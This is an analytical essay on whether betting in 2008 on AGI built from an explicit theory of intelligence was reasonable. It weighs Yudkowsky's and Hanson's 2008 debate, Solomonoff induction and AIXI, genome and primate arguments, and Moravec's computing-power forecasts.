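# Was it reasonable in 2008 to bet on AGI built from a theory of intelligence?

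## What was bet in 2008, and how to judge a bet

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine able to do roughly the full range of human intellectual work. Nobody had built one by 2008, and the few people who took AGI seriously disagreed about what was missing. The roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil had published forecasts that tied AGI mainly to the growth of computing power. The researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky thought AGI required deep ideas about how intelligence works, and that modest hardware would be enough once somebody had them.

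Yudkowsky worked at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a non-profit he had co-founded in 2000 that became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. The institute was well outside the mainstream. An interviewer who talked with him on camera in 2008 later counted him among smart people who believe preposterous things, in Scientific American's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*.

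The Institute wanted an AGI that would be safe by design. Yudkowsky developed theories of the parts of a mind before there was an artificial one to study. His *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) described the field's goal as understanding intelligence and creating a mind at or above the human level. It then set out the design features and cognitive architecture that he thought would make such a mind benevolent. His *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002) divided general intelligence into specialised, interdependent processes on five levels: code, sensory modalities, concepts, thoughts and deliberation.

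The insistence on theory came largely from a worry that an AI able to rewrite its own code might change its goals by accident. In a 2006 draft of *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, a chapter published by Oxford University Press in 2008, Yudkowsky pointed to how engineers verify computer chips with 155 million transistors. A human picks the intermediate steps, one program generates a formal proof, and a simpler program checks it. A proof of ten billion steps is then as reliable as a proof of ten. An AI that checked its own changes in a similar way might keep its goals through a very long series of rewrites. This requires what we can call principled AGI, whose builders can explain from a theory of intelligence why each part of the design works.

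### How AI turned out

The most capable AI systems of December 2026 are large neural networks, which are systems of connected units with numerical weights. Developers train each network on enormous quantities of text and other data instead of writing the knowledge in by hand, repeatedly adjusting the weights to reduce its errors. This training takes data centres full of specialised chips. The resulting systems write software, prove theorems and do much other work that used to require an educated person. Researchers can trace some of what happens inside a network, but they cannot fully explain why it answers as it does. In *Intelligence Isn't Ineffable*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares compare present-day AI to alchemy rather than chemistry. Yudkowsky had made the same comparison in 2006, about the hopes that some early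 researchers placed in neural networks. Neural networks became much more capable between the two comparisons. People still dispute whether any existing system is AGI, but the systems closest to it are all large neural networks.

### Four claims inside one bet

It is tempting to set this outcome beside the Institute's plan and call the bet lost. But "the bet" bundles together four claims, and someone could hold any of them without the rest:

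- AGI would first come from people with an explicit understanding of how intelligence works.
- It would need little computing power.
- Neural networks of the kind known in 2008 were not the way to it.
- Research money and effort should follow the principled route.

The first three are forecasts, while the fourth is a decision, which depends on what is at stake as well as on what is likely.

The best record of Yudkowsky's position is a debate he had with Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, on a blog in November and December 2008. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts. The two mainly argued about how fast an AI could improve itself once it began to, but the question of what AI is made of kept coming up.

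Yudkowsky's position on explicit understanding was less simple than the claim in the list. In a post on 7 December, he attacked the habit of looking for ways to build AI without knowing how intelligence works, but he granted that duplicating a human brain from detailed scans and evolving an intelligence by brute computation would both succeed if people pursued them long enough. Four days later he listed his positions. His "desired case" was a Friendly AI, one with goals its makers had deliberately specified, built with deep insight. His "default case" was an unfriendly AI built by researchers with "shallow insights". In 2006 he had already warned that people might arrive at AI by gradually accumulating working algorithms, without anyone deeply understanding how they worked together.

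He hoped that principled AGI would come first but feared that something else would happen by default, so calling this a flat forecast overstates what he predicted. He did assert that intelligence is mostly a matter of architecture and that architecture is mostly a matter of deep insights. It is fair to hold him to that claim, and to hold the Institute to its plan's assumption that a principled design was attainable before the careless ones arrived.

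Hanson questioned this assumption. He wrote that some systems are just a mass of details, and that anyone relying on powerful insights has to ask how often such insights occur and how many the job would take. Twenty insights that each doubled a system's effectiveness would multiply it about a million times, and he thought even that was nowhere near enough. Yudkowsky replied that whether compact insights exist is a separate question from whether anyone is likely to find them in reasonable time. He was right to separate them, because a simple theory of general intelligence could exist and still be two hundred years away, in which case a plan that needed it soon would fail.

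The claim about computing power applies only to well-designed minds. Yudkowsky wrote that a *well-designed* mind should do more than a human does, with less sensory data and fewer computing operations. A poorly understood system that consumes a power station's output does not refute this, since nobody claims that it is well designed. He thought that evolving an intelligence might take a computer the size of the Moon. The forecast that the first AGI will need little computing power therefore depends on the claim about understanding. It may hold if the deep ideas come first, but his reasoning gives no grounds for expecting it otherwise.

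Yudkowsky was blunter about neural networks. In the post of 7 December, he recounts being asked whether he is using them and answering "I think emphatically not." The post also lists proposals for building AI without understanding it. The first is to calculate how many operations the human brain performs each second, raise enough venture capital for a supercomputer that can match it, and run the most advanced neural network algorithms available. This roughly describes what companies later did. Yudkowsky conceded that two other methods on the list, brain duplication and artificial evolution, would eventually work, but he did not say the same of this one. He did say that a belief in building AI without understanding is "not necessarily false", and much of his complaint was about treating ignorance as a virtue. The words "of the kind known in 2008" also make the forecast open to dispute, because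 later networks differ from the old ones in size and layout but share the basic method of adjusting weights to reduce error. Someone who considers the layout essential will judge the forecast more favorably than someone who considers the method essential.

The decision about money and effort can be sound even if every forecast above it turns out wrong. For example, Hanson doubted that a single AI project would race ahead of the world, but he told Yudkowsky that someone should be working on plans for that case "even if the chances of it happening are rather small". He objected that if enough people overestimated the chance, that scenario would draw too much attention away from other futures. The later success of neural networks does not settle this dispute over how much effort to spend.

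Hanson's preferred scenario also shows how easily some of the forecasts could have failed while others came true. He favored whole-brain emulation, in which engineers scan a particular human brain and run a copy of it in software. If that had arrived first, the claim about explicit understanding would have been wrong, and probably the claim about computing power too, but the claim that the neural networks of 2008 were not the way to AGI would have been right.

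A bundle of forecasts is also usually less likely to come true than any one of them, so a person can believe every part of a programme and still have good reason to doubt the whole. Suppose somebody gives each of the three forecasts a 70% chance. If the forecasts were independent, the chance that all three come true would be 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34%. The real figure would be higher, because a good theory of intelligence would make cheap AGI more likely, but it could not exceed the chance of the least likely of the three.

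### Sound judgement and good results

A stranger offers Ann a bet on the toss of a fair coin. She would win 6 dollars on heads and lose 10 dollars on tails. On average she would lose 2 dollars (half of 6, minus half of 10), so she declines, and the coin then lands heads.

Ann would have won, but she was still right to decline, and a neighbour who took the bet and won 6 dollars was wrong to take it. Over a hundred tosses, he could expect to lose about 200 dollars. A judgement is sound when it fits what the person could know at the time, whatever the result. People find this hard to keep in mind. In experiments, they have rated a decision lower after learning that it ended badly.

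A *credence* is the probability that a person gives to a claim. Ann's credence in heads is 50%, but her decision also depends on how much the bet pays. If the stranger had offered 12 dollars on heads, she would have had the same credence but an average gain of 1 dollar, and so a reason to accept. The Institute's choice of research likewise combines a credence about where AGI would come from with the value of a safe outcome.

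Credences ought to change with evidence, and the *likelihood ratio* measures by how much. It is the probability of the evidence under one hypothesis divided by its probability under another. The odds after seeing the evidence equal the odds before it multiplied by this ratio. Yudkowsky gave the idea behind the ratio in a comment to Hanson, describing Bayes' rule as updating on evidence that seems more likely in one case than in another.

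Suppose Ann knows that the stranger drew the coin at random from a bag of ten, nine of them fair and one with two heads. Before any toss, the odds that it is the two-headed coin are 1 to 9. That coin always lands heads and a fair one does so half the time, so each head has a likelihood ratio of 2, which doubles the odds. After one head the odds are 2 to 9, a credence of about 18%. After five heads in a row they are 32 to 9, or about 78%, so Ann should now think she probably has the two-headed coin, even though a fair coin could have produced the same run.

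The numbers for AGI are much rougher, but the same method applies. A fact from before 2009 supports the theory-first view only to the extent that it was more probable if AGI was going to come from explicit theory than if it was going to come from trained networks. For instance, it was close to certain either way that nobody would have built AGI by 2008, so that fact should hardly have changed anyone's estimate.

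A bet can miss because of a *forecasting error*, *bad luck*, or some of each. A forecasting error means holding odds that the evidence available at the time did not support. Bad luck is a poor result from odds that were sound on that evidence. If Ann had said, with no reason to suspect the coin, that tails had a 90% chance, she would have made a forecasting error even if tails came up. If the evidence in 2008 supported a 30% chance that AGI would come first from explicit theory, and it came from trained networks instead, then someone who said 80% made a large forecasting error and someone who said 30% made none. If the evidence supported 80%, the person who said 80% was unlucky.

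Odds on AGI are harder to judge than odds on a coin, for two reasons. There will be only one first AGI, so we can't check the odds against a hundred results, as we could with coin tosses, and can only go back to the evidence. Yudkowsky also seldom stated his views in a form that is easy to check. His list of positions of 11 December contains words such as "likely" and "default" but no probabilities, so anyone who wants to measure his error has to estimate his credence first, and an honest estimate will be a range.

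### The cut-off date

Only results that were public by 31 December 2008, a few weeks after Yudkowsky and Hanson finished the main part of their debate, count as evidence here. Later results are excluded even if they would have settled the question, and that includes everything large neural networks have done since.

Later texts are still useful as evidence of what people believed. For example, *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, 2010) gives the Institute's aim as reducing the risk of catastrophe from an "intelligence explosion", in which machines make themselves smarter and so become better at making themselves smarter still. This helps show what the Institute saw as its purpose, but a forecaster in 2008 could not have used it. Recollections written after neural networks had succeeded need even more care, because their writers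 already knew the outcome.

The 2013 book is still a usable source for the debate itself, because what matters is the date of each post. Its foreword mentions minor updates, corrections and added citations, so a reader whose argument depends on a single word should check that word in the original post.

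## The case for building AGI from a theory of intelligence

In one of the November 2008 posts that he and Hanson collected, Yudkowsky defined an insight as a piece of knowledge that makes a whole range of problems easier to solve. His confidence in theory rested on this idea. He contrasted understanding addition, which makes special tricks unnecessary, with imaginary creatures that evolve arithmetic piecemeal. They first acquire the ability to add five to a number, then the ability to add six to odd numbers, and eventually they have so many special cases that a general ability to add would no longer help them survive.

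The *insight-driven view* is the forecast that AGI depends mainly on finding a few ideas of this kind, and will need only modest computing power once somebody finds them. If it is right, a small non-profit has a real chance, because it can look for ideas without a supercomputer.

### Alchemy before chemistry

Yudkowsky argued from the history of science in *Artificial Mysterious Intelligence*, a post of 7 December 2008. He wrote that stars, chemical reactions and living things had all once seemed mysterious. Alchemists memorised long lists of things that acid could do and complained that the Philosopher's Stone was difficult to make, but most of them did not think that their ignorance of molecules was holding them back. Once scientists had the right concepts, the work became much easier, and they could also tell what was possible.

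He thought AI was still at the alchemical stage, and that people who do not understand intelligence tend to feel that intelligence itself is impenetrable, so they look for a way around it. His examples included running neural networks on a brain-sized supercomputer, waiting for intelligence to emerge from a sufficiently complex Internet, and typing in common-sense facts until intelligence emerges from them. In his view, all these plans let a person believe in a coming AI without being able to explain how it would think.

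He made this charge against both of the old camps in AI. Symbolic AI, also called GOFAI ("good old-fashioned AI"), consists of programs that reason with hand-written symbols and rules. The connectionists, who preferred neural networks, complained for years that such programs were not parallel or fuzzy enough. But they never asked how all those logical deductions would add up to intelligence, because they could not have answered the same question about their own networks.

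When a reader objected that serious researchers had long since given up faith in mysterious algorithms, Yudkowsky agreed that much of the field had. He thought this faith survived mainly among people trying to build AGI, so his criticism applies to much less of the field. He praised statistical learning because its practitioners can often say, in abstract terms, what kind of regularity an algorithm assumes and exploits. This is a fairly low standard of understanding, since a learning method could meet it even if nobody could explain the particular solutions it found.

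The history of science is a good reason to expect that somebody will eventually understand intelligence, but a weaker reason to expect that this will happen before somebody builds AGI. Brewers made beer for thousands of years before anyone knew what yeast was. Ignorance did stop alchemists from making gold, but Yudkowsky needed some reason to think that building AI was more like making gold than like making beer.

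Yudkowsky's concession that copying the brain or evolving an AI would eventually work makes this argument harder to sustain. Evolution works without understanding, so the concession implies that blind search can produce intelligence. The remaining disagreement is over how much search that would take, and Yudkowsky thought it would take an enormous amount. Training a neural network is also a search that can succeed without anyone understanding the result, but it is much better guided than random mutation. He did not try to estimate how much less search it might need.

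### What Yudkowsky said about neural networks

In November he had written a more careful post on whether AI ought to be logical or connectionist, much of it a short history of neural networks. The perceptron of 1957 multiplied each input by a weight, added the results, and answered yes or no depending on the sign of the total. It could learn to separate two sets of cases only if a straight line, or its equivalent in more dimensions, could divide them. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert pointed out in 1969 that it could not learn, for example, to answer yes only when exactly one of two inputs is on. More layers would help if the units responded non-linearly, but nobody knew how to adjust the weights of such a network.

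*Backpropagation* solved the problem by working backwards from the error. It calculates, layer by layer, how much the error would change if each weight changed slightly, then adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. Yudkowsky called this "ridiculously simple". He wrote that if he hadn't known the history, he would have guessed that getting from the perceptron to backpropagation would take a couple of hours, but by his dates it took seventeen years.

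This short idea covers a huge range of problems, so it is a good example of what he meant by an insight. It is less encouraging for a plan that needs several more such ideas soon.

He was also fairer to neural networks than his reputation suggests. He said that backpropagation works well on a wide class of real-life problems and involves deeper mathematics than the syllogisms of symbolic AI. He even thought a neural network easier to analyse than a symbolic program, because more of the real thinking happens on the chip, where someone can look at it. He believed that symbolic systems would never become generally intelligent, "even if you run them on a computer the size of the moon", but he said that this followed from his own view of intelligence and that the failure of a thousand such programs was not even suggestive evidence for it. Likewise, he did not think any particular conclusion followed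 from the fact that neural networks had by then gone thirty years without producing AGI.

He scorned the way connectionists marketed their method as a rebellion against cold logic, as if there were only two ways to build an AI and every failure of one counted in favour of the other. He offered counterexamples that fit neither camp. One was a robot that learned to run within about a minute. Its network had some twenty simulated neurons, each with its own equation, and its builders knew exactly how it worked. Still, in the comments he described himself as "no fan of neurons", and elsewhere he wrote that a standard artificial network resembles a brain about as much as a voodoo doll resembles its victim.

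These remarks express a low opinion of neural networks but offer very little argument against them. Yudkowsky refuted a bad argument in their favour, but that did not make them any less promising. A network's lack of close resemblance to a brain is no evidence that it cannot become intelligent, and Yudkowsky should have agreed, since he thought the brain was poorly designed. He also objected that opaque networks would be unsafe, but an unsafe system can still work.

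### A human mind on a desktop computer

On 2 December 2008, Yudkowsky commented that somebody could probably build a mind of roughly human power on a desktop computer of the day, or maybe even one from 1996, because he thought evolution had not designed the brain very well. Neurons fire around a hundred times a second, while an ordinary processor ran at two billion cycles a second, and he suspected that much of the brain's parallelism merely made up for its slowness. He called this a "very rough eyeball estimate" with no real numbers behind it.

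The next day he described the scenarios his analysis allowed. In one, programmers with only partial insight improve an AI fairly smoothly, perhaps to average human ability. The AI cannot do AI research itself, and it either already uses huge amounts of hardware or gains little from more. He thought this less likely than a sudden takeoff but could not rule it out, and he said it would count to some degree as "a hit against me". The debate was conducted mostly without numbers, and this is one of the few places where he named in advance an outcome that would be evidence against his view.

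### Intelligibility as a forecast

Two years later, *How Intelligible is Intelligence?* (Salamon, Rayhawk and Kramár, 2010) gave the clearest statement of the view as a forecast. Anna Salamon and Stephen Rayhawk worked at the Institute, and János Kramár was a visiting fellow there. The paper defined the *intelligibility of intelligence* as the extent to which a few simple principles, like those of physics, are enough to derive algorithms that are both general and efficient. If intelligence were completely unintelligible in this sense, such algorithms could only be a collection of separate tricks for separate problems.

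For the high end of the scale they quoted John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, who joked that human-level AI might take 1.7 Einsteins, 2 Maxwells, 5 Faradays and 0.3 Manhattan Projects, with the project coming after the breakthroughs. For the low end they cited the psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, who saw the mind as a Swiss army knife of separate tools that evolution had added one by one. Their main point was that many disputes about the future of AI come down to where on this scale the truth lies:

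| | If intelligence is highly intelligible | If it is not |
|---|---|---|
| How human-level AI arrives | Through a conceptual breakthrough, with little warning | Gradually, through black-box technologies |
| What brain science contributes | Researchers see why the brain works, and build AI on the same principles before anyone can emulate a whole brain | Developers copy heuristics from the brain |
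| What happens past the human level | AIs are much better than people at designing AI, so growth may be sudden | Growth stays gradual |
| Whether people can make it safe | Possibly, with designs transparent enough to demonstrate safety | Not by proof or control in advance, because the system is too complicated |

Supporters of this approach draw much of their evidence from animals. If intelligence follows from simple principles, evolution should be able to produce a smarter animal by adding more copies of existing brain structures, much as an engineer makes a parallel computer faster by adding more circuits. A bigger brain should not help much by itself if intelligence is a collection of special tricks, because copying old tricks does not produce new ones. Similarly, no simple edit turns the first half of the Manhattan phone book into the second half. Brain size correlates with intelligence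 among humans, among rats and across species, as the simple-principles view predicts. Complex learning also evolved separately in octopuses and their relatives, crows, parrots, elephants and primates, which suggests that it is not very hard to evolve from a simple nervous system.

Other evidence was more mixed. People are very good at vision and navigation but poor at long mental arithmetic, so human intelligence looks more like a set of special skills used for general purposes. The scientific method has made whole societies more capable, but so have potato farming and Arabic numerals. In AI, some progress had come from general ideas such as Bayesian networks, which represent how the probabilities of different things depend on one another, and some from special tricks such as Google's method for ranking web pages. Salamon and colleagues concluded that all this "weakly" favoured intelligibility,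 and called the evidence extremely preliminary.

Nearly all the studies they relied on had appeared by 2008, so a forecaster at the end of that year could have made the same argument. But they treated "the gradual addition of hardware" as an alternative to intelligibility, even though their best evidence is that brains get cleverer when evolution adds more of the same hardware. We would also expect this if the simple principle were a learning rule, and if most of a mind's abilities came from running it on a large network for a long time. Such a rule could fit on a page even if nobody could understand how the trained mind worked. The table has no column for this case, which would match the left column in the simplicity of its principles and the right column in nearly everything else.

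The correlation between intelligence and brain size is evidence against the view that the mind is a Swiss army knife of specialized tools. But the correlation is about equally probable whether general intelligence has a short *design*, which people could understand part by part, or a short *learning rule* that needs a great deal of training. It therefore gives little reason to favor the short design, which building AGI from a theory of intelligence required.

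### A short program that no computer can run

The most impressive theoretical evidence for a simple theory of intelligence was a method of prediction that Ray Solomonoff introduced in 1964. *Solomonoff induction* predicts the next symbol in a sequence by considering every possible computer program that could have produced the sequence so far. It gives each program p a weight of 2^(−ℓ(p)), where ℓ(p) is the program's length in bits, so each additional bit halves the weight. The total weight of a sequence x is

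M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)), summed over all programs p whose output begins with x,

and the predicted probability that the next symbol is 1 is M(x1) / M(x), where x1 is the sequence x followed by a 1.

Suppose the sequence so far is 01010101. One program writes "01" forever and is 20 bits long. Another writes "01" four times and then 1 forever, and is 30 bits long. Both fit the data, but the first program is 10 bits shorter, so it gets 2^10 (1,024) times as much weight. If these were the only two candidates, the method would give a probability of about 99.9% that the next symbol is 0. This turns the old advice to prefer simple explanations into an exact rule. If the data come from some computable probability distribution, the method's predictions converge on the true probabilities.

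Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, extended this from predicting to acting. His ideal agent, AIXI, repeatedly chooses an action and then receives an observation and a reward. At each step it considers every program that could be generating its experience, weights the programs as Solomonoff did, and picks the action with the highest expected total reward. Hutter pointed out that unlimited computing power would make perfect chess trivial but not driving a car, because nobody had properly defined the problem a driver has to solve. He offered AIXI as a definition of that kind.

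Salamon and colleagues noted that general-purpose learning algorithms of this sort fit easily in 100 lines of Python. That doesn't mean intelligence is simple, because no computer can run the ideal version. No general procedure can determine which programs will ever produce the observed data. Hutter also described a version that only considers programs up to l bits long and runs each for t steps. Its running time is on the order of t × 2^l. If l is 100 bits, about a dozen characters of text, 2^l is already more than 10^30.

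A program that plays perfect chess by examining every possible continuation is also very short, but no computer could finish calculating its first move. It is short because chess has simple rules, and its length is little guide to what a good practical chess program looks like. Salamon and colleagues recognized this limit and wrote that Solomonoff induction does not show whether similarly general algorithms can run on realistic hardware, or whether such algorithms would be simple.

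In 2006 Shane Legg, a researcher at the Swiss institute IDSIA, proved in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* that a computable predictor cannot be both simple and very powerful. For any predictor of sequences of 0s and 1s, one can write a second program that runs it at every step and outputs the opposite of its prediction. The predictor gets every symbol wrong, yet the second program is only slightly longer than the predictor. So every predictor fails on some sequence that is about as simple as the predictor. A predictor able to learn *all* sequences up to a given complexity must therefore be at least about that complex itself, even with unlimited data and computing time.

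Legg concluded that only very complex algorithms can be truly powerful predictors. His proof does not rule out a short algorithm that works well in our world, because it depends on a sequence constructed to defeat the predictor, and natural sequences presumably aren't constructed that way. He also showed that a simple predictor can learn some extremely complex sequences, such as a long random string that repeats forever. But the proof does mean that we can't assume a working version will be elegant just because the ideal is. It also leaves open whether programmers would have to write in a powerful predictor's complexity or a short training procedure could extract it from data.

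Researchers at the time understood that the ideal could not be built in practice but valued it anyway. *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History* (2006) describes the universal approach as infeasible, but also as the first mathematically sound theory of AI and a yardstick for later work. *A Monte Carlo AIXI Approximation* (2009) introduced a feasible agent that samples possible futures instead of examining them all, and predicts with a restricted family of models instead of every program. In *On the Computability of AIXI*, Leike and Hutter (2015) proved that finite computation cannot even approximate the original AIXI, although it can approximate an agent that earns nearly as much reward.

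Theorists have since connected this work with large neural networks. According to *From AGI to ASI* (2026), the AIXI framework is the best current understanding of machine superintelligence in the limit, and training a large model to predict data could in principle approach the universal predictor. *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (2026) points out that there is no general mathematical equivalence between that predictor and transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (Li and Teng, 2026), which calculates how much a predictor's errors grow as it departs from the ideal, begins by noting that nobody fully understands why large language models acquire such broad abilities. A forecaster in 2008 could not have known any of this, but it illustrates how a short theory of ideal prediction can be correct, and even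 describe roughly what a trained network is doing, without making the network understandable.

### A brain in a box in a basement

Some of the most vivid statements of the insight-driven view date from June 2011, when Yudkowsky and Hanson debated at the trading firm Jane Street Capital. They debated whether the first to reach an intelligence explosion would quickly control much more of the world than the pioneers of farming and industry had. *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011* (Hanson, 2011) reports that the audience favoured Yudkowsky by 45 votes to 40 before the debate and Hanson by 33 to 32 afterwards.

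Yudkowsky said that he and his colleagues tended to picture "a brain in a box in a basement", a phrase he had borrowed. In this scenario, a small team combines some deep new insights with what other scientists have published, works in its basement for a while, and produces an AI smart enough to reprogram itself. Hanson compared this to a Bond villain who invents a whole technology on a private island.

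A small team in a basement could build AGI only if few insights were missing. Yudkowsky guessed "about ten more", definitely not one or a thousand, and probably not a hundred. He had looked through *The MIT Encyclopedia of the Cognitive Sciences*, taken Judea Pearl's work on causality as an example of one insight, and judged how many more of that size the field still lacked. This estimate could include only gaps that somebody already knew about, and he admitted that it was more intuitive than his other arguments.

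His argument from the genome sounds more quantitative. He said that human DNA holds about 750 megabytes of information, at least 90% of which is almost certainly junk. This leaves no more than 75 megabytes for the whole body, of which the brain is only a part. He concluded that the brain is "not a very complicated artifact" compared with Windows Vista, the Microsoft operating system that went on general sale in 2007.

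Readers commenting on the *Partial Transcript of the Hanson-Yudkowsky June 2011 Debate* disputed the figures. They argued that some of the supposed junk DNA may have a function, and that DNA does nothing without a living cell, which carries information of its own. One reader also made the better point that the number of bytes hardly matters, because a megabyte containing a thousand deep insights would be much harder to understand than an enormous file that describes ordinary parts and contains only ten such insights.

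A further difficulty, even if Yudkowsky's figures are right, is that the genome is far too small to list the brain's connections. In *One Half an Argument*, published by Edge, Kurzweil had already put the genome's useful information at only 23 million bytes. The brain has around 100 trillion connections, or more than four million for each of those bytes. Kurzweil concluded that the genome specifies processes which begin with a good deal of randomness and then organise themselves.

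The genome limits the length of the recipe for a brain, not the complexity of the adult brain, which also depends on years of experience. A small genome is strong evidence against the idea that somebody must write out all of a mind's knowledge by hand. But we should expect a genome of about this size whether the recipe is a short learning rule or a short, understandable design. Yudkowsky himself wrote in November 2008 that neurons probably have fairly general learning methods built in, and gave as an example gradient descent, the downhill adjustment that backpropagation makes possible. The genome does offer some support for his claim that a good mind needs little data, since a child learns to talk and reason within a few years. But evolution took hundreds of millions of years to find a recipe that good, and we can't infer from its shortness how long people would need to find one.

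An older argument compares humans with chimpanzees. On 2 December 2008, Yudkowsky said that the gap between them "lightly suggests" a threshold past which a few final changes make a mind far more powerful, though he allowed that the gap might instead be the sum of many small changes. By 2011 he was more confident. He argued that humans and chimpanzees separated only about five million years ago, too recently for much new machinery to evolve, and that they have almost exactly the same brain areas, though some of ours are larger. Yet chimpanzees do no science. He took this as "really strong information" that a mind's architecture matters more than its content (the knowledge and skills it has accumulated).

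Hanson doubted that architecture explained the gap. He thought a mind was more like New York, which is powerful because of the many people and things in it, not its street plan, and he suspected that humans' ability to work together socially set them apart. Yudkowsky had a fair answer to the simplest version of this. People have raised apes in human surroundings, and one of them, a bonobo named Kanzi, learned a remarkable amount but did not become a scientist, so human company is evidently not enough without a human brain.

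But the most obvious difference between a human brain and a chimpanzee's is size. If enlarging some parts of a nearly unchanged design makes a brain far more capable, then enlarging a system that already learns may be a good way to make it intelligent. Yudkowsky came close to saying this in 2008, when he wrote that biology suggests the returns on extra processing power do not diminish on the way to human intelligence, provided the programmers are at least as good as natural selection at writing software to use it. Humans also learn from one another through language, so each person gets far more instruction than any chimpanzee does. A larger network with much more to learn from would explain the gap about as well as one missing idea. The comparison therefore favours simple general principles over many special tricks, as the genome does, but it gives little reason to expect that people will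 understand the mind before they build it.

### The claim in 2025

In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares still argue that intelligence can be understood. They observe that people who declared something beyond science have usually been wrong, as the vitalists were about life. They argue that intelligence must have some regular structure, because more or less the same genes that gave us brains for chipping handaxes gave us brains that invented nuclear reactors. They think there is plainly more to discover between the levels of single neurons and everyday psychology. They also say that researchers have already made progress, citing Solomonoff's way of weighing hypotheses and the chess computer Deep Blue, whose workings people fully understand.

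They also concede that there may be no short and complete description of how ChatGPT works, and that scientists might still find it hard to understand after decades of study. They reply that this shows only that one particular mind is messy, not that intelligence has to be. That is correct, and the success of neural networks does not refute it. But the claim is now about what people could understand in principle, and they add that humanity is nowhere near that understanding. The Institute's 2008 plan needed the theory to come before the first AGI.

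## The case from computing power: Moravec and Kurzweil

In May 1976 Hans Moravec, a student of John McCarthy's at Stanford, finished an essay arguing that AI researchers had about a millionth of the computing power they needed. McCarthy wrote a reply the same month doubting this claim. Their disagreement was still unsettled at the end of 2008.

*The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE* (Moravec, 1976) compares AI with early aviation. Inventors with weak engines found flight very difficult, but with enough power, Moravec wrote, "a shingle will fly". Engineers could then improve the wings by flying bad aeroplanes, which is quicker than deriving the best design from first principles. He expected AI to develop the same way, with clumsy programs on fast machines coming before elegant ones. This is an early statement of the *compute-driven view*, the forecast that the timing of AGI will depend mainly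 on the growth of computing power.

He also pointed out, as Salamon and colleagues did later, that intelligence had evolved separately in several kinds of animal, and concluded that it might be easier to build than people assumed.

To measure the gap, Moravec estimated that the human visual system applies about a thousand simple operations, such as detecting edges, to each million-point image and handles ten images a second, which makes 10,000 whole-image operations a second. The PDP-10, the computer that AI laboratories then used, needed 160 seconds for one such operation, so it was about 1.6 million times too slow. He divided this by ten because a program could skip parts of the picture. A separate estimate, based on how often the brain's neurons can change state, put the gap at a factor of about a million.

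McCarthy (1976), in *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec*, answered that the ideas of the time might not be adequate even with "a billion times the present processing power", a thousand times what Moravec asked for. He thought existing computers could reach human-level intelligence if programmed well enough, but he conceded that the shortest path to AI might well include Moravec's millionfold increase.

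His best objection used Moravec's own arithmetic. If a thousand operations of 160 seconds each are enough to process an image fully, a PDP-10 can do it in 160,000 seconds, or about 44 hours. Moravec had already used several times that much computer time, so if he lacked only speed, he should have been able to demonstrate vision, though slowly.

I think this refutes the claim that researchers already knew how to solve vision by brute force, which McCarthy called "simply false". It is weaker evidence against the claim that they needed faster computers. Nobody knew which thousand operations to use, and finding out would take many attempts. A thousand attempts at 44 hours each would take a PDP-10 five years, while a machine a million times faster would finish in under three minutes. Moravec had said that more power would let researchers compare rival schemes by experiment. On this reading, computing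 power matters most while people are still looking for the program.

### A brain measured by its retina

Moravec revised his estimate for decades, and published the best-known version in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998). He measured speed in millions of instructions per second (MIPS). He started from the retina because biologists understood it unusually well and robot vision programs did a similar job.

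The optic nerve has about a million fibres, and each reports an edge or a movement in one patch of the image, about ten times a second. A robot vision program needed roughly 100 instructions for one such detection. The retina's work therefore comes to

1,000,000 detections × 100 instructions × 10 per second = 10^9 instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS.

The brain has about 100,000 times the volume of the retina, which gives

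1,000 MIPS × 100,000 = 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 instructions per second.

This estimate is for an efficient program that does the same work as the brain's circuits, taking perhaps a thousand neurons at a time. Moravec said it was probably too low for simulating the neurons themselves. He also checked it against the chess computer Deep Blue, which he rated at a thirtieth of his figure for the brain. The comparison supports his estimate only if Garry Kasparov used about a thirtieth of his brainpower on chess, which Moravec had no independent way to measure.

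Anders Sandberg raised a more serious problem in the *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (Hanson, Sandberg and others, 1998). The retina is a thin, highly optimised sheet, so it may be a poor sample of the brain. He noted that the brain has only 1,000 to 10,000 times as many neurons as the retina. He thought this made Moravec's figure too small, but using that ratio lowers it to between 1 million and 10 million MIPS. Sandberg also counted signals between columns of cells in the cortex, which gave 10 billion MIPS. Moravec defended volume as the better measure, since evolution can build two small neurons as easily as one large one.

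These estimates differ by a factor of 10,000. That would be too imprecise for most engineering, but it matters less for a forecast based on exponential growth. If computing power per dollar doubles every year, a hundredfold error moves the date by less than seven years.

### Prices and dates

In 1976 Moravec expected the cost of computing to fall a hundredfold in five years and tenfold in the five years after that. By about 1986, a million dollars would buy as much computing power as a million small computers, which would put human equivalence within reach.

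In *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec estimated that matching the human brain would take 10 trillion operations a second. If prices kept falling, a $10 million supercomputer would have that power before 2010, and a $1,000 personal computer would have it by 2030. Ten years later he raised the estimate to 100 trillion, because he now based it on brain volume instead of the number of neurons. But computing prices were falling faster by then, so he still expected home computers to reach it before 2030.

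By 1998 Moravec had price data for 150 machines going back to 1900. Computing power at a given price had doubled every two years after World War II, every 18 months in the 1980s, and about every year in the late 1990s. Personal computers of 1997 ran at a little over 100 MIPS, about twenty doublings short of the brain's computing power. They would match it around 2017 if power doubled every year, around 2027 if it doubled every 18 months, and around 2037 if it doubled every two years.

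| Forecast made | Speed, operations per second | Price | Expected | Reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1976 | about 1 trillion | $1 million | about 1986 | by 2004 |
| 1988 | 10 trillion | $10 million | before 2010 | by 2004 |
| 1988 | 10 trillion | $1,000 | by 2030 | about 2017 |
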